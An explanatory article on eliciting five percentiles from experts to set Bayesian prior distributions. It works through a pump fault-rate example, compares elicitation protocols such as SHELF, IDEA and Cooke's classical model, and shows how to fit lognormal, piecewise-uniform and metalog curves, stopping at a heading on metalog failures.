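# Asking experts for five percentiles to set a prior distribution: method, evidence and limits

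## What five percentiles say about an expert's uncertainty

Expert elicitation is the structured questioning of a specialist to express what they know about an uncertain quantity as a probability distribution. Analysts usually use it when data are unavailable, costly or unreliable (Kiefer, 2016, *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*). In 2014, for example, UK health planners needed to know how common long-term illness would be among people aged 85 and above in 2035. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes the one-day workshop in which five health specialists worked out a distribution for the answer. In an elicitation, the analyst asks the expert for a few points of the distribution, fits a curve to them, and combines the curve with any data that become available. In the five-percentile format, those points are the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

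A probability distribution gives the probability that the true value lies in any given range. A percentile, also called a quantile, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. An expert whose 25th percentile is 35 sees a 25% chance that the true value is below 35. The expert considers the true value equally likely to be above or below the 50th percentile, or median. The 25th and 75th percentiles, or quartiles, divide each of the ranges below and above the median into two equally likely parts. A prior distribution, or prior, describes what someone believes about the quantity before taking new data into account.

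### An engineer's five numbers

Suppose an engineer has to estimate the long-run rate of a rare fault in a certain type of pump, measured in faults per year per million pumps in service. The manufacturer has almost no records of this fault, but the engineer knows the design and has worked on similar ones. The engineer's five percentiles are 20, 35, 50, 75 and 140.

The long-run rate has one true value, which nobody knows. The distribution describes the engineer's uncertainty about that value, so another engineer with different experience could give a different distribution for the same pump without either having made a mistake. The distribution does not describe how yearly fault counts vary. Those counts would scatter around the long-run rate even if the engineer knew the rate exactly.

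Five percentiles cut the possible values into six intervals, and the probability of each follows by subtraction.

| Faults per year per million pumps | Probability | Probability per unit of rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 20 to 35 | 20% | 1.33% |
| 35 to 50 | 25% | 1.67% |
| 50 to 75 | 25% | 1.00% |
| 75 to 140 | 20% | 0.31% |
| Above 140 | 5% | no upper limit stated |

The 50% range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, here from 35 to 75. The 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, here from 20 to 140, so the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 20 and a 5% chance that it is above 140.

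The right-hand column, which gives each probability divided by the width of its interval, shows that the engineer's belief is most concentrated between 35 and 50, just below the median. It thins out slowly towards high values, with the 95th percentile 90 units above the median and the 5th only 30 below it. This rightward skew is common for rates, which cannot fall below zero but can turn out several times higher than expected. The engineer's numbers are nearly symmetric when measured as ratios, since the 5th percentile is the median divided by 2.5 and the 95th is the median multiplied by 2.8.

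A mean and a standard deviation, the usual summary of centre and spread, would have hidden most of this. A normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) with a median of 50 and a 95th percentile of 140 would have a 5th percentile of −40, but a fault rate cannot be negative. *bayprior* (2026), which presents a software package for building priors, gives the same reason for offering percentile questions: they can capture lopsided beliefs that a mean and a standard deviation cannot. Kiefer notes another reason, a common view that people find percentiles easier to state than quantities such as the mean, and *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) cites earlier research that particularly recommends percentile questions.

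Engineers have set priors from percentiles for decades. *Gamma prior distribution selection for Bayesian analysis of failure rate and reliability*, a 1977 paper from Los Alamos, starts with an engineer who gives a failure rate a 50% chance of being below 0.001 and a 5% chance of being below 0.00001. It then finds the one gamma distribution that matches both percentiles. Two are enough because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters. Any further percentile tests whether a gamma distribution fits the expert's beliefs.

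### How a prior combines with data

Bayes' rule is used to revise a prior when data arrive. For each candidate value of the quantity, the analyst multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing exactly these data if that value were true. Rescaling the products to add up to 100% gives the posterior distribution. Suppose the manufacturer watches 20,000 pumps for a year and sees no fault. If the true rate were 50 per million, the manufacturer would expect one fault, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37%. If the true rate were 140, that chance would be about 6%. The data therefore cut the odds of 140 against 50 to roughly a sixth of the odds in the engineer's prior. If the manufacturer had watched only 200 pumps, the two chances would have been 99% and 97%, and the posterior would have been almost identical to the prior. When there are few data,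 nearly every candidate value fits them about equally well, so the result depends on the expert's judgment.

A training example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the yearly rate of a rare event at a nuclear plant. The prior comes from industry-wide records and has a mean of 0.036 and a 90% range of 0.0046 to 0.092. One event in 9.2 years of operation gives, on its own, a rate of about 0.109. The posterior mean is 0.049, with a 90% range of 0.011 to 0.11, so the estimate moved less than a fifth of the way from the prior mean to the observed rate. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials*, a 2025 guide to small cancer trials, describes the posterior mean this way, as a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean.

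The prior carries less weight as data accumulate. In *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*, Lin and Johnson (2016) start from a prior mean of 10 failures per million running hours and suppose that the equipment never fails. The estimate falls to 9.5 after 1,000 hours, 7.3 after 10,000, 3.4 after 100,000 and 0.9 after a million. O'Hagan accepts that when the data are strong, careful elicitation may be worthwhile for only a few of a model's unknowns, or for none.

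When data are weak, the width of the prior matters as much as its centre. Lüdecke, Makowski and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing informative priors in Bayesian regression models*, studied falls among 526 hospital patients, very few of whom had both severe dementia and a fall. A conventional analysis estimated that the odds of a fall were 8.87 times as high with severe dementia as with mild or no dementia, but the 95% interval, 1.66 to 165, was too wide to be much use. Adding a prior from earlier research, centred on 3.5 with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1.28 and 9.59, changed the estimate to 4.01 and narrowed the interval to 1.99 to 8.78. For the same patients, an equally narrow prior centred on the opposite effect gave an estimate of 1.23. Making that contrary prior five times wider raised the estimate to 5.77.

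The width of an expert's ranges matters because it affects how much data it takes to shift the prior. If an engineer gives 40 to 65 as a 90% range but knows no more than another who gave 20 to 140, the analyst's prior will take far more contrary data to shift than it should.

### Calibration, informativeness and consistency

Calling an expert's percentiles reliable can mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

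An expert is well calibrated if the true values fall within the stated ranges as often as the stated probabilities imply. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for forecasting methods: events that a method gives a probability *p* should occur with relative frequency *p*. Suppose the engineer answers 20 questions about fault rates that the analyst can look up. If the engineer is well calibrated, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the 90% ranges and about 10 inside the 50% ranges. If only 12 fall inside the 90% ranges, the engineer is overconfident, because the ranges are too narrow for what the engineer knows. If 18 fall inside the 90% ranges but all of the true values lie above the medians, the engineer is still badly calibrated, because the answers underestimate fault rates. A single answer can't show whether the engineer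 is well calibrated. Even if the true rate for the pump turned out to be 160, the engineer had given that outcome a small but real chance.

Informativeness is how concentrated a stated distribution is, whether or not it is right. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare experts who estimate a percentage. One gives 40, 50 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and another gives 30, 50 and 70. Both have the same best estimate, but the first is more informative. An analyst can see this without knowing the true value, whereas calibration depends on both the answers and the facts, as *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) points out. That paper calls concentration "sharpness".

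Those three authors also show that a forecaster can be well calibrated but of little use. In their simulation, a computer draws a new "state of the weather" in each of 10,000 rounds, then an outcome that scatters around that state. An ideal forecaster sees the state and centres each forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always issues the same distribution, which describes all outcomes over the long run. Both pass the standard calibration check, since 5% of outcomes fall below their stated 5th percentile, 25% below their 25th, and so on. But the climatological forecaster's ranges are about 41% wider. An engineer could do the same by giving the same five numbers for every component in the factory, copied from the spread of fault rates across all of them. Over many components this engineer would look well calibrated, but the analyst would learn nothing specific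 to the pump.

Gneiting and his co-authors conclude that a forecaster should aim for the most concentrated distributions that are still calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce narrow ranges. Hanea and Nane write that an expert who is informative but poorly calibrated shows only overconfidence.

Psychologists who design tests use "reliability" to mean consistency: the same person scores similarly across questions and occasions. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, measured it by recruiting 1,147 people online for a series of surveys. In one question, respondents forecast the closing value of the US dollar against the Russian ruble on a given day. They gave the values that they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the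 first and fifth surveys was 0.58, where 0 would mean that the earlier score is no guide to the later one and 1 that it is a perfect guide. Good forecasters therefore tended to stay good, though people's relative scores changed considerably. The respondents were members of the public, not specialists. Consistent forecasters also aren't necessarily accurate, since an engineer whose ranges are always half as wide as they should be will consistently score badly. Consistency matters to the analyst because testing experts on questions with known answers makes sense only if their scores indicate how well they will do on the question whose answer is unknown.

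### What the evidence has to settle

Experts' ranges may contain the truth less often than the stated probabilities imply. O'Hagan reports that in studies where people gave 95% intervals, perhaps as few as 65% of the intervals contained the true value. There are several competing explanations, and under some of them the choice of questions is more at fault than the people who answered. O'Hagan still thinks it unwise to rely on 5th and 95th percentiles to describe an expert's uncertainty, and prefers to ask for the median and the quartiles. In Roger Cooke's classical model, by contrast, experts are scored on questions with known answers and weighted by their scores, and Hanea and Nane report that its practitioners usually ask for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, though some studies add the 25th and 75th.

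The five-percentile format includes both sets. In principle, the 25th and 75th percentiles add a good deal to the other three. If the engineer had stated only 20, 50 and 140, an analyst who spread the probability evenly between those points would have put the 75th percentile at 100, and so the chance of a rate above 100 at 25%. The engineer put the 75th percentile at 75, and spreading the probability evenly between all five numbers lowers that chance to about 17%. The two extra answers also show how heavy the tails are relative to the middle, which no set of three percentiles can do. The engineer's 90% range is three times as wide as the 50% range, compared with about 2.4 times in any normal distribution. All of this assumes that the engineer can tell a 25% chance from a 20% or 30% one, and is not just guessing at points between the other three.

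## How the five questions are asked

Few people can name a 25th percentile on request, so the analyst asks the expert to compare chances. Preparing for these comparisons takes up most of the elicitation session. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* records that the five specialists at the 2014 workshop on long-term illness spent the morning on training, a practice question and the evidence, and started on their first real quantity at 14:15.

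### Defining the quantity

Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, separate uncertainty from ambiguity. An observation would remove uncertainty, whereas ambiguity goes away only when people agree on what their words mean. "Faults per year per million pumps in service" is still ambiguous, because an engineer may wonder whether a pump on standby is in service, or whether a pump that fails twice has one fault or two. Two engineers who interpret the phrase differently will give different percentiles even if they believe the same things about the pump. Cooke and Goossens accept that no wording is perfect, and would stop refining it once the remaining ambiguity is not worth the effort of removing.

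Their guide came out of a study of nuclear accident models, which contain a harder case. The models use one figure for how fast a contaminant settles on pasture, but the real speed can vary tenfold between species of grass. If the pasture near a nuclear plant has a single unknown species, the expert's distribution should cover the whole spread between species. If several species grow there, the speed varies across the pasture itself, and the expert is uncertain only about the mix of species. The analyst has to say which case applies before the expert can answer.

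The pump question has a similar problem. If the analyst asks how many faults a million pumps would have in a year, the engineer may include the random variation from year to year. At a true rate of 50, the count would usually fall between 36 and 64. Asking for the rate per million among 100 million pumps removes nearly all of this variation, because the observed rate would then almost always be between 48 and 52. The question is still about something a person could in principle count. Bojke, Soares and colleagues, in *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, call such a quantity observable, meaning that a simple calculation would estimate it if the data existed. Their team developed the UK Medical Research Council (MRC) reference protocol, a set of default methods for health care decisions.

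The team's shorter article, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021), recommends asking clinicians for proportions or frequencies and working out odds ratios, variances and regression coefficients from the answers. This is because clinicians know patients and outcomes, but few have much training in statistics. According to the article, no empirical evidence supports this advice. The team's *Review of SEE guidelines* (SEE stands for structured expert elicitation) covers 16 guidelines from various fields. Only five recommend asking about observable quantities, such as proportions. Three allow direct questions about a model's parameters if people understand them well enough, and one, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), advises against such questions.

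Sometimes the analyst can split a hard quantity into easier parts. The number the planners wanted from the 2014 workshop depended on the rate of long-term conditions per thousand people in 2012, the percentage change in that rate by 2035, and the size of the population in 2035. Good data or projections existed for the 2012 rate and the population, so the specialists had to judge only the percentage change.

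Hanea and Nane warn that experts struggle when a question uses the inverse of the quantity they normally think about. The engineer may be used to thinking about the running time between faults, where a rate of 50 per million per year is one fault in 20,000 pump-years. The analyst can let the engineer answer in pump-years and convert afterwards, because percentiles, unlike means, can be converted by taking reciprocals. The order reverses, so the 95th percentile of the time, 50,000 pump-years, becomes the 5th percentile of the rate, 20 per million per year.

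### Choosing and preparing the experts

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, cite research showing that age, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of good judgment. They would accept as an expert anyone who can understand the questions, and aim for 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", the four stages of their method. The MRC team wants at least five experts, including some from outside the project, and a record of their conflicts of interest. An engineer who works for the pump's manufacturer, for example, has a reason to hope that the fault rate is low.

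O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software. O'Hagan looks for four to eight experts who will listen to each other. He would not invite someone who naturally defers to another member, and would ask a very senior expert with fixed views to send those views in writing. An analyst can also use SHELF with a single expert after trivial changes.

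Nearly everyone who writes about elicitation recommends training, and EFSA's first attempt to question experts by email shows why. The agency sent detailed written instructions, but the answers made clear that the experts had either not read or not understood them. This led to an online course. Training usually covers subjective probability, common biases and a practice question. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, point out that the recommendation to train experts comes from good practice, and that nobody has rigorously measured how much training improves their judgments.

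Protocols differ on when to show experts the evidence. In SHELF, the analyst compiles a dossier beforehand, asks the experts to add to it, and goes through it with them before the first question. Otherwise they may rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often recent work or their own. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background information until the experts have given a first round of answers, because people can fix on a number in the briefing even if it is irrelevant. In the classical model, the briefing must also leave out the answers to the calibration questions.

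### From plausible limits to percentiles

Suppose the analyst follows SHELF for the opening questions. The analyst first asks the engineer for a lower and an upper limit such that a true rate outside them would be very surprising, and the engineer writes down 10 and 200. The analyst then asks the engineer to imagine that someone has measured the rate as 210. If the limits are right, the engineer should think the measurement is probably wrong. But the engineer would be inclined to believe it, and so raises the upper limit to 250.

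The analyst asks for the median next. The engineer suggests 60, and the analyst asks whether the engineer would rather bet that the true rate is above or below that. The engineer would bet on below, so 60 is too high. At 50 the engineer has no preference, so 50 is the median. The analyst should avoid proposing values, because doing so can pull the engineer's answer towards them.

For the lower quartile, the analyst asks the engineer to suppose that the true rate is below 50 and to split that range into two equally likely parts. The engineer splits it at 35. Since the range below 50 has half the probability, each part has a quarter, and 35 is the 25th percentile. The same question about the range above 50 gives an upper quartile of 75. The engineer should now find all four ranges equally likely: below 35, 35 to 50, 50 to 75, and above 75. The analyst can test this with a new comparison, by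 asking whether the true rate is as likely to be between 35 and 75 as outside that range.

Halving cannot produce the 5th and 95th percentiles, because splitting the lowest quarter repeatedly leaves 12.5% in the tail, then 6.25%, then about 3%, so the engineer has to judge a small probability directly. Cooke and Goossens treat a probability as one person's degree of belief, which an observer can measure from that person's choices. The engineer therefore chooses between two imaginary bets with the same prize. One wins if the true rate is above some value, and the other wins if the engineer draws the one red ball from a bag of 20. At a value of 110 the engineer would bet on the rate, which means that a rate above 110 seems more likely than one in twenty. At 180 the engineer would choose the bag. At 140 the two bets are equally attractive, so 140 is the 95th percentile. Repeating the procedure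 with a bet that the true rate is below the value gives a 5th percentile of 20.

The bag gives the engineer something concrete to compare with a 5% chance. But it doesn't give the engineer experience of rare outcomes, and O'Hagan's objection to 5th and 95th percentiles is that people can barely tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance.

### Checking, drawing and revising

Each of the five answers must be higher than the one before, and none may equal a physical limit. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gives 3 as both the 5th percentile and the median, and 10 as the 95th percentile. These answers imply a 45% chance that the value is exactly 3, which is impossible for a quantity that can vary continuously. If the engineer gave zero as the 5th percentile of the fault rate, that would imply a 5% chance of a negative rate.

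Such answers are not always careless. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert has to say how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the median is one, the only lower whole number is zero, so the expert has no acceptable 5th percentile to give. Rewording the question in terms of relative frequencies sometimes helps. If it doesn't, analysts usually shift the answer by a tiny amount, such as 0.00000001, so that the software will accept it. The shift makes the answers usable but adds no information from the expert.

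Five percentiles also let the analyst check the curve against the expert's answers, which three or fewer may not. The *Review of SEE guidelines* describes a technique of asking for one more number than the curve needs. Suppose the analyst draws a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 50 and a spread that matches the engineer's quartiles as closely as possible. The curve puts the 5th percentile at about 20, as the engineer did, but the 95th at about 127 instead of 140. It gives a 3.4% chance of a rate above 140, while the engineer gave 5%. The analyst shows the engineer the curve and asks about the gap. The engineer may decide that 140 was a little high. If the engineer instead has a reason for the longer tail, such as a type of seal that sometimes fails in batches, the analyst should look for a different curve.

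At the 2014 workshop, the group rejected the first curve because it was symmetrical, unlike their judgments. They accepted a lognormal curve that started at −2%, which ruled out any larger fall in the rate of illness, because they were content to ignore that possibility. The group gave a 20% chance to a rise of more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had put it below 25%. O'Hagan reports that the experts had reasons for keeping this figure when he questioned it, but nobody wrote them down, so a later reader cannot tell whether the figure is defensible.

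### How the main protocols differ

The pump session uses elements of several protocols. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends three for groups: SHELF, the classical model, and EFSA's version of Delphi, a method in which experts answer questionnaires in rounds and see anonymous summaries between rounds. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares these with IDEA and the MRC protocol for use in health care.

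| Protocol | What each expert states | How experts take part |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Plausible limits, then median, then quartiles (or the two values that split the range into three equally likely parts) | Alone, then in a discussion that ends in one agreed distribution |
| Classical model | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, sometimes also the 25th and 75th | Alone |
| IDEA | Lowest plausible value, highest plausible value, best guess, and confidence that the range contains the truth | Alone, then in a discussion, then alone again |
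| EFSA Delphi | Plausible limits, median and quartiles, as in SHELF | Alone and usually remotely, in two or more rounds |
| MRC | Either percentiles or the probabilities of ranges set by the analyst | Alone, with discussion afterwards if useful |

Only the classical model has the five-percentile format as a standard option. Experts in a SHELF or EFSA Delphi session also give five numbers, but the outer two have no stated probability. O'Hagan lets experts treat them as a 95% range, a 99% range or "almost sure". SHELF's software does not use them to fit a curve unless the curve needs limits. Relabelling them as 5th and 95th percentiles would therefore be a mistake. They also can't be scored as the classical model requires, because a "plausible" range doesn't specify how often the truth should fall outside it.

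**Extremes or median first.** O'Hagan starts with the limits so that experts consider the full range of possibilities before settling on a favourite value. The effects of the two limits on the median may then roughly cancel out. An expert who begins with a best estimate may set the range too close to it. Hemming and colleagues start with the extremes for the same reason, and use the words "plausible" and "realistic" to discourage useless limits, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. One advantage of starting with the median is that equal odds are easier to judge than a small chance, but SHELF keeps this advantage by using equal odds straight after the limits. Soares and colleagues list "extremes first" as advice in all five protocols. The *Review of SEE guidelines* found it in only three of its 16 guidelines: SHELF, IDEA and one from the nuclear field.

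In IDEA, experts give a range and then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that it contains the true value. The analyst rescales all the ranges to one level, usually 80% or 90%, so that experts can compare them. Hemming and colleagues chose this format because earlier research found less overconfidence when people named their own level than when they were given a fixed one. If the engineer gave limits of 25 and 110, a best guess of 50 and a confidence level of 70%, the analyst would multiply the distance from 50 to each limit by 90/70, which gives a 90% range of about 18 to 127.

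This rule is easy to explain but crude. In a normal distribution, the 90% range is about 1.59 times as wide as the 70% range, but the rule multiplies the width by only 90/70, or 1.29, so the rescaled range will tend to be too narrow for an expert whose beliefs are roughly bell-shaped. Hemming and colleagues use the rule mainly to draw graphs for the discussion, and they tell experts to change any rescaled range that does not match their beliefs. They also leave open whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode, and state that the basic protocol was not designed to produce a probability distribution. An analyst who needs a prior would have to settle these points with the experts first.

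With percentiles, all the numbers come from the expert. The analyst can instead divide the possible values into set ranges and ask for the probability of each, often by having the expert place counters in a row of bins. O'Hagan finds that experts like the counters, but worries that they will arrange them into a pleasing shape instead of thinking about probabilities. The MRC team allows both methods. Its experiments had found them about equally accurate, and participants somewhat preferred the counters. Soares and colleagues go further and list set ranges as the MRC protocol's preferred method. They also suggest avoiding percentile questions when experts have little statistical background and there is no time to train them.

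**Alone or in a group.** In SHELF, IDEA and the classical model, experts give their first answers privately, so that a senior or forceful colleague can't sway them. In the classical model these answers are final. O'Hagan thinks this wastes knowledge, because experts never hear each other's evidence. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one expert gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After a discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

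The MRC team still prefers to question clinicians separately. Clinicians may disagree because they see different kinds of patients, and a push for consensus could hide those differences. Group sessions are also hard to arrange when experts are few and decisions are urgent.

### How far the guidelines agree

The MRC team reports that the 16 guidelines, published between 1990 and 2018, agree fully on only a few points. These are that analysts should break complicated quantities into simpler ones, recruit five to ten experts, make everyone's role clear, pilot the questions, record the experts' reasons, and combine the answers only after the elicitation. The team's own tables show less agreement than this. Eight guidelines explicitly recommend a pilot, a ninth implies it, and the other seven have no entry. Five guidelines mention breaking quantities down, all as an option.

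Five guidelines recommend percentiles or similar methods, and another five list them as an option. Six allow set ranges, but none recommends them as its main method. The guidelines agree less on whether to question experts individually or in groups. Five recommend individual questioning and a sixth implies it, one recommends group elicitation, two recommend a combination, and most of the others leave the choice to the analyst.

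Many analysts follow no protocol closely. Soares and colleagues cite a review of health modelling studies up to June 2021, which found 40 that used structured elicitation and 112 that used informal or unclear methods. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a systematic review, found that studies of patients' long-term survival typically started from SHELF but often changed it considerably. Readers who know only that a study used SHELF may therefore know little about which questions the experts answered.

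The MRC team found a lack of empirical evidence on almost every choice in an elicitation. Where the guidelines agreed, it assumed that they were right and adopted their advice. But the guidelines borrow from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. EFSA's Delphi method, for instance, takes its questions from SHELF. Hanea, Hemming and Nane list basic matters that still need research, including which question format is best, how many questions an expert can answer in a day, and whether asking for limits makes people think about how they could be wrong.

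A proper comparison of whole protocols would be difficult. O'Hagan explains that researchers would need to recruit many genuine experts, assign them to protocols at random, and repeat this for many quantities whose true values later became known. Hanea and her co-authors know of no such experiment with enough participants to be convincing. The first test they could find of SHELF's group judgments against known answers, published by Williams and colleagues in 2020, involved three experts.

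## Turning five percentiles into a prior distribution

The engineer's answers fix five points on the cumulative distribution function, the curve that gives the probability that the true fault rate is at or below each value. Bayes' rule requires a probability density at every candidate rate, so the analyst has to fill in the curve between the five points and beyond the outer two. Infinitely many curves pass through them, and most analysts choose one by assuming a shape. Three common shapes give the same average fault rate from the engineer's answers but different probabilities for very high rates.

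### Spreading the probability evenly

The simplest choice is a piecewise-uniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles. The bottom and top 5% need outer limits, which the engineer never stated. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, describe the usual rule in the classical model: take the range from the lowest to the highest answer and extend it by 10% at each end. The engineer's answers span 120 units, so the limits are 8 and 152. The mean is the sum of each interval's midpoint times its probability:

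0.05 × 14 + 0.20 × 27.5 + 0.25 × 42.5 + 0.25 × 62.5 + 0.20 × 107.5 + 0.05 × 146 = 61.25

The 99th percentile is four-fifths of the way from 140 to 152, at about 150.

This shape is meant to add as little as possible to what the expert said. Of all the distributions with these limits and percentiles, it departs least from a flat one, as measured by Shannon relative information. It can still be unrealistic. The engineer's density rises from 0.31% per unit just below 140 to 0.42% just above it, because the rule spreads the top 5% of the probability over only 12 units. An engineer who saw the graph would probably object that 145 should not be more likely than 135.

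When several experts answer, the rule sets the limits using the lowest and highest answers from the whole group, and on calibration questions it also includes the true value. Suppose a second engineer gives a 95th percentile of 400 and nobody gives an answer below 20. The upper limit is then 438 for everyone, and the first engineer's 99th percentile rises from 150 to 378, even though the first engineer's answers have not changed.

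### Fitting a lognormal curve

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity has a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The logarithm of any percentile *x* is therefore

ln *x* = μ + σ*z*

where *z* is the same percentile of the standard normal distribution. For the five percentiles, *z* is −1.645, −0.674, 0, 0.674 and 1.645. The equation describes a straight line, so the analyst can plot the logarithms of the five answers against the five values of *z* and find the line that fits best by least squares.

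The logarithms of 20, 35, 50, 75 and 140 are 2.996, 3.555, 3.912, 4.317 and 4.942. Because the *z* values are symmetric around zero, μ is the average of the logarithms, 3.944. The slope σ is the sum of the products *z* ln *x* divided by the sum of the *z*², which is 3.715/6.321, or 0.588. The fitted percentiles are 19.6, 34.7, 51.6, 76.8 and 135.8. None matches the engineer's answer exactly, because two parameters usually cannot match five percentiles, but the largest difference is about 3%. The fitted distribution has a mean, exp(μ + σ²/2), of 61.4 and a 99th percentile of 203.

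Two of the five answers are enough to determine a lognormal distribution, so the other three can test whether that shape fits the engineer's beliefs. If the engineer had given only three percentiles, just one would be left for this test.

### Which errors to minimise

A least-squares fit depends on which errors the analyst squares. SHELF's software minimises the squared differences between the stated cumulative probabilities and the fitted ones, according to its manual page *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, writes that practice has largely settled on this criterion. Graziadio and Wilson (2020), in *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations*, instead minimised the squared differences between the stated percentiles and the fitted ones. The criteria give three slightly different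 lognormal curves for the engineer's answers.

| Errors that the analyst squares | μ | σ | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cumulative probabilities | 3.93 | 0.57 | 130 | 193 |
| In the logarithms of the percentiles | 3.94 | 0.59 | 136 | 203 |
| In the percentiles themselves | 3.93 | 0.61 | 139 | 211 |

In the tail, a large error in the rate corresponds to only a small error in probability. The first curve's 95th percentile is 10 units below the engineer's 140, but the curve still puts 96.1% of the probability below 140, where the engineer put 95%. Under SHELF's criterion, an error on the logarithmic scale therefore counts about 15 times as much at the median as at the 5th or 95th percentile. The criterion suits an analyst who trusts the middle answers most, as O'Hagan does. Squaring errors in the percentiles themselves instead gives the largest percentiles the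 most weight, so the fitted 95th percentile stays close to 140.

SHELF's software fits several families of curves and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. These include the normal, *t* and skew-normal, as well as the gamma and lognormal if the expert gives a lower limit, and the beta if the expert gives both limits. The manual warns that with only three answers, the skew-normal is likely to fit best because it has three parameters. The "best fit" may then only show which family has the most parameters. Five answers allow a fairer comparison because none of these families can generally match all five.

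Even the best-fitting distribution may change the expert's answers more than the analyst expects. In an example in the SHELF guide, the expert gives a 25% chance that a quantity is below 25, but the fitted beta curve gives 28.3%. The software displays such differences so the analyst can ask whether the expert accepts them.

Graziadio and Wilson's evaluation of a home urine test for flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, shows how much the fitting method can matter. For each probability in their model, experts gave a best estimate and lower and upper values that the truth was unlikely to lie outside. The researchers treated the outer values as 5th and 95th percentiles, though the question had not mentioned 5%. They fitted one set of beta curves to all three numbers and another to only the best estimate and upper value. For the proportion of flare-ups that would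 be missed without the test, the first method gave a 95% interval of 0.166 to 0.239, and the second gave 0.130 to 0.287, which is more than twice as wide.

### Curves that match the percentiles exactly

An analyst who doesn't want to alter the expert's answers can use a family of distributions whose parameters are the percentiles themselves. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews these families. Most are easiest to write as a quantile function, which takes a probability and returns the corresponding percentile.

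The Myerson distribution uses the median and two percentiles equally far from it, such as the 5th and 95th. For the engineer, the distance from 50 up to 140 is three times the distance from 20 up to 50, and the quantile function is

*Q*(*u*) = 50 + 90 × (3^*k* − 1)/2, with *k* = *z*/1.645

where *z* is the standard normal percentile for probability *u*. The function returns exactly 20, 50 and 140 at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. It puts the quartiles at 33.7 and 75.6, close to the engineer's 35 and 75 but not equal to them. The three percentiles have used up all three adjustable numbers, so the quartiles can only serve as a check.

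Johnson quantile-parameterized distributions have the same restriction. They take three percentiles, plus one or two limits that the expert must supply. Perepolkin and colleagues fitted such a distribution to five percentiles that EFSA had obtained for the proportion of imported citrus fruit infested by a moth, and the curve passed through three of the five. Among the families they reviewed that have an explicit quantile function, only the metalog can match more than three percentiles.

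The metalog starts from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Its quantile function is μ + *sL*, where μ is now the centre, *s* sets the spread and *L* = ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) for probability *y*. The metalog lets μ and *s* vary with *y*. With five terms, it is

*M*(*y*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂*L* + *a*₃(*y* − 0.5)*L* + *a*₄(*y* − 0.5) + *a*₅(*y* − 0.5)²

Putting in the five probabilities and the five answers gives five linear equations for the five coefficients. At the median, every term except the first is zero, so *a*₁ is 50. Half the width of the 90% range and half the width of the 50% range give two equations:

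60 = 2.944*a*₂ + 0.45*a*₄
20 = 1.099*a*₂ + 0.25*a*₄

These make *a*₂ about 24.8 and *a*₄ about −29.1. The midpoints of the two ranges are 80 and 55, which are 30 and 5 above the median, and they give the other two equations:

30 = 1.325*a*₃ + 0.2025*a*₅
5 = 0.2747*a*₃ + 0.0625*a*₅

So *a*₃ is about 31.7 and *a*₅ about −59.4. The curve passes through all five answers, and its 99th percentile is 207.

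| Curve | 5th | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th | 99th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-uniform | 20 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 140 | 150 | 61.3 |
| Lognormal (least squares on logarithms) | 19.6 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 76.8 | 135.8 | 203 | 61.4 |
| Five-term metalog | 20 | 35 | 50 | 75 | 140 | 207 | 60.9 |

The three curves have means within one unit of each other, but the chance of a rate above 200 is zero for the first, 1.1% for the second and 1.2% for the third.

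The metalog also gives a probability of about 0.4% to negative fault rates. The analyst can guarantee positive rates by fitting the metalog to the logarithms of the answers and converting back. This log version still matches all five percentiles, but it has a heavier upper tail, with a 99th percentile of 225.

### When a metalog fails

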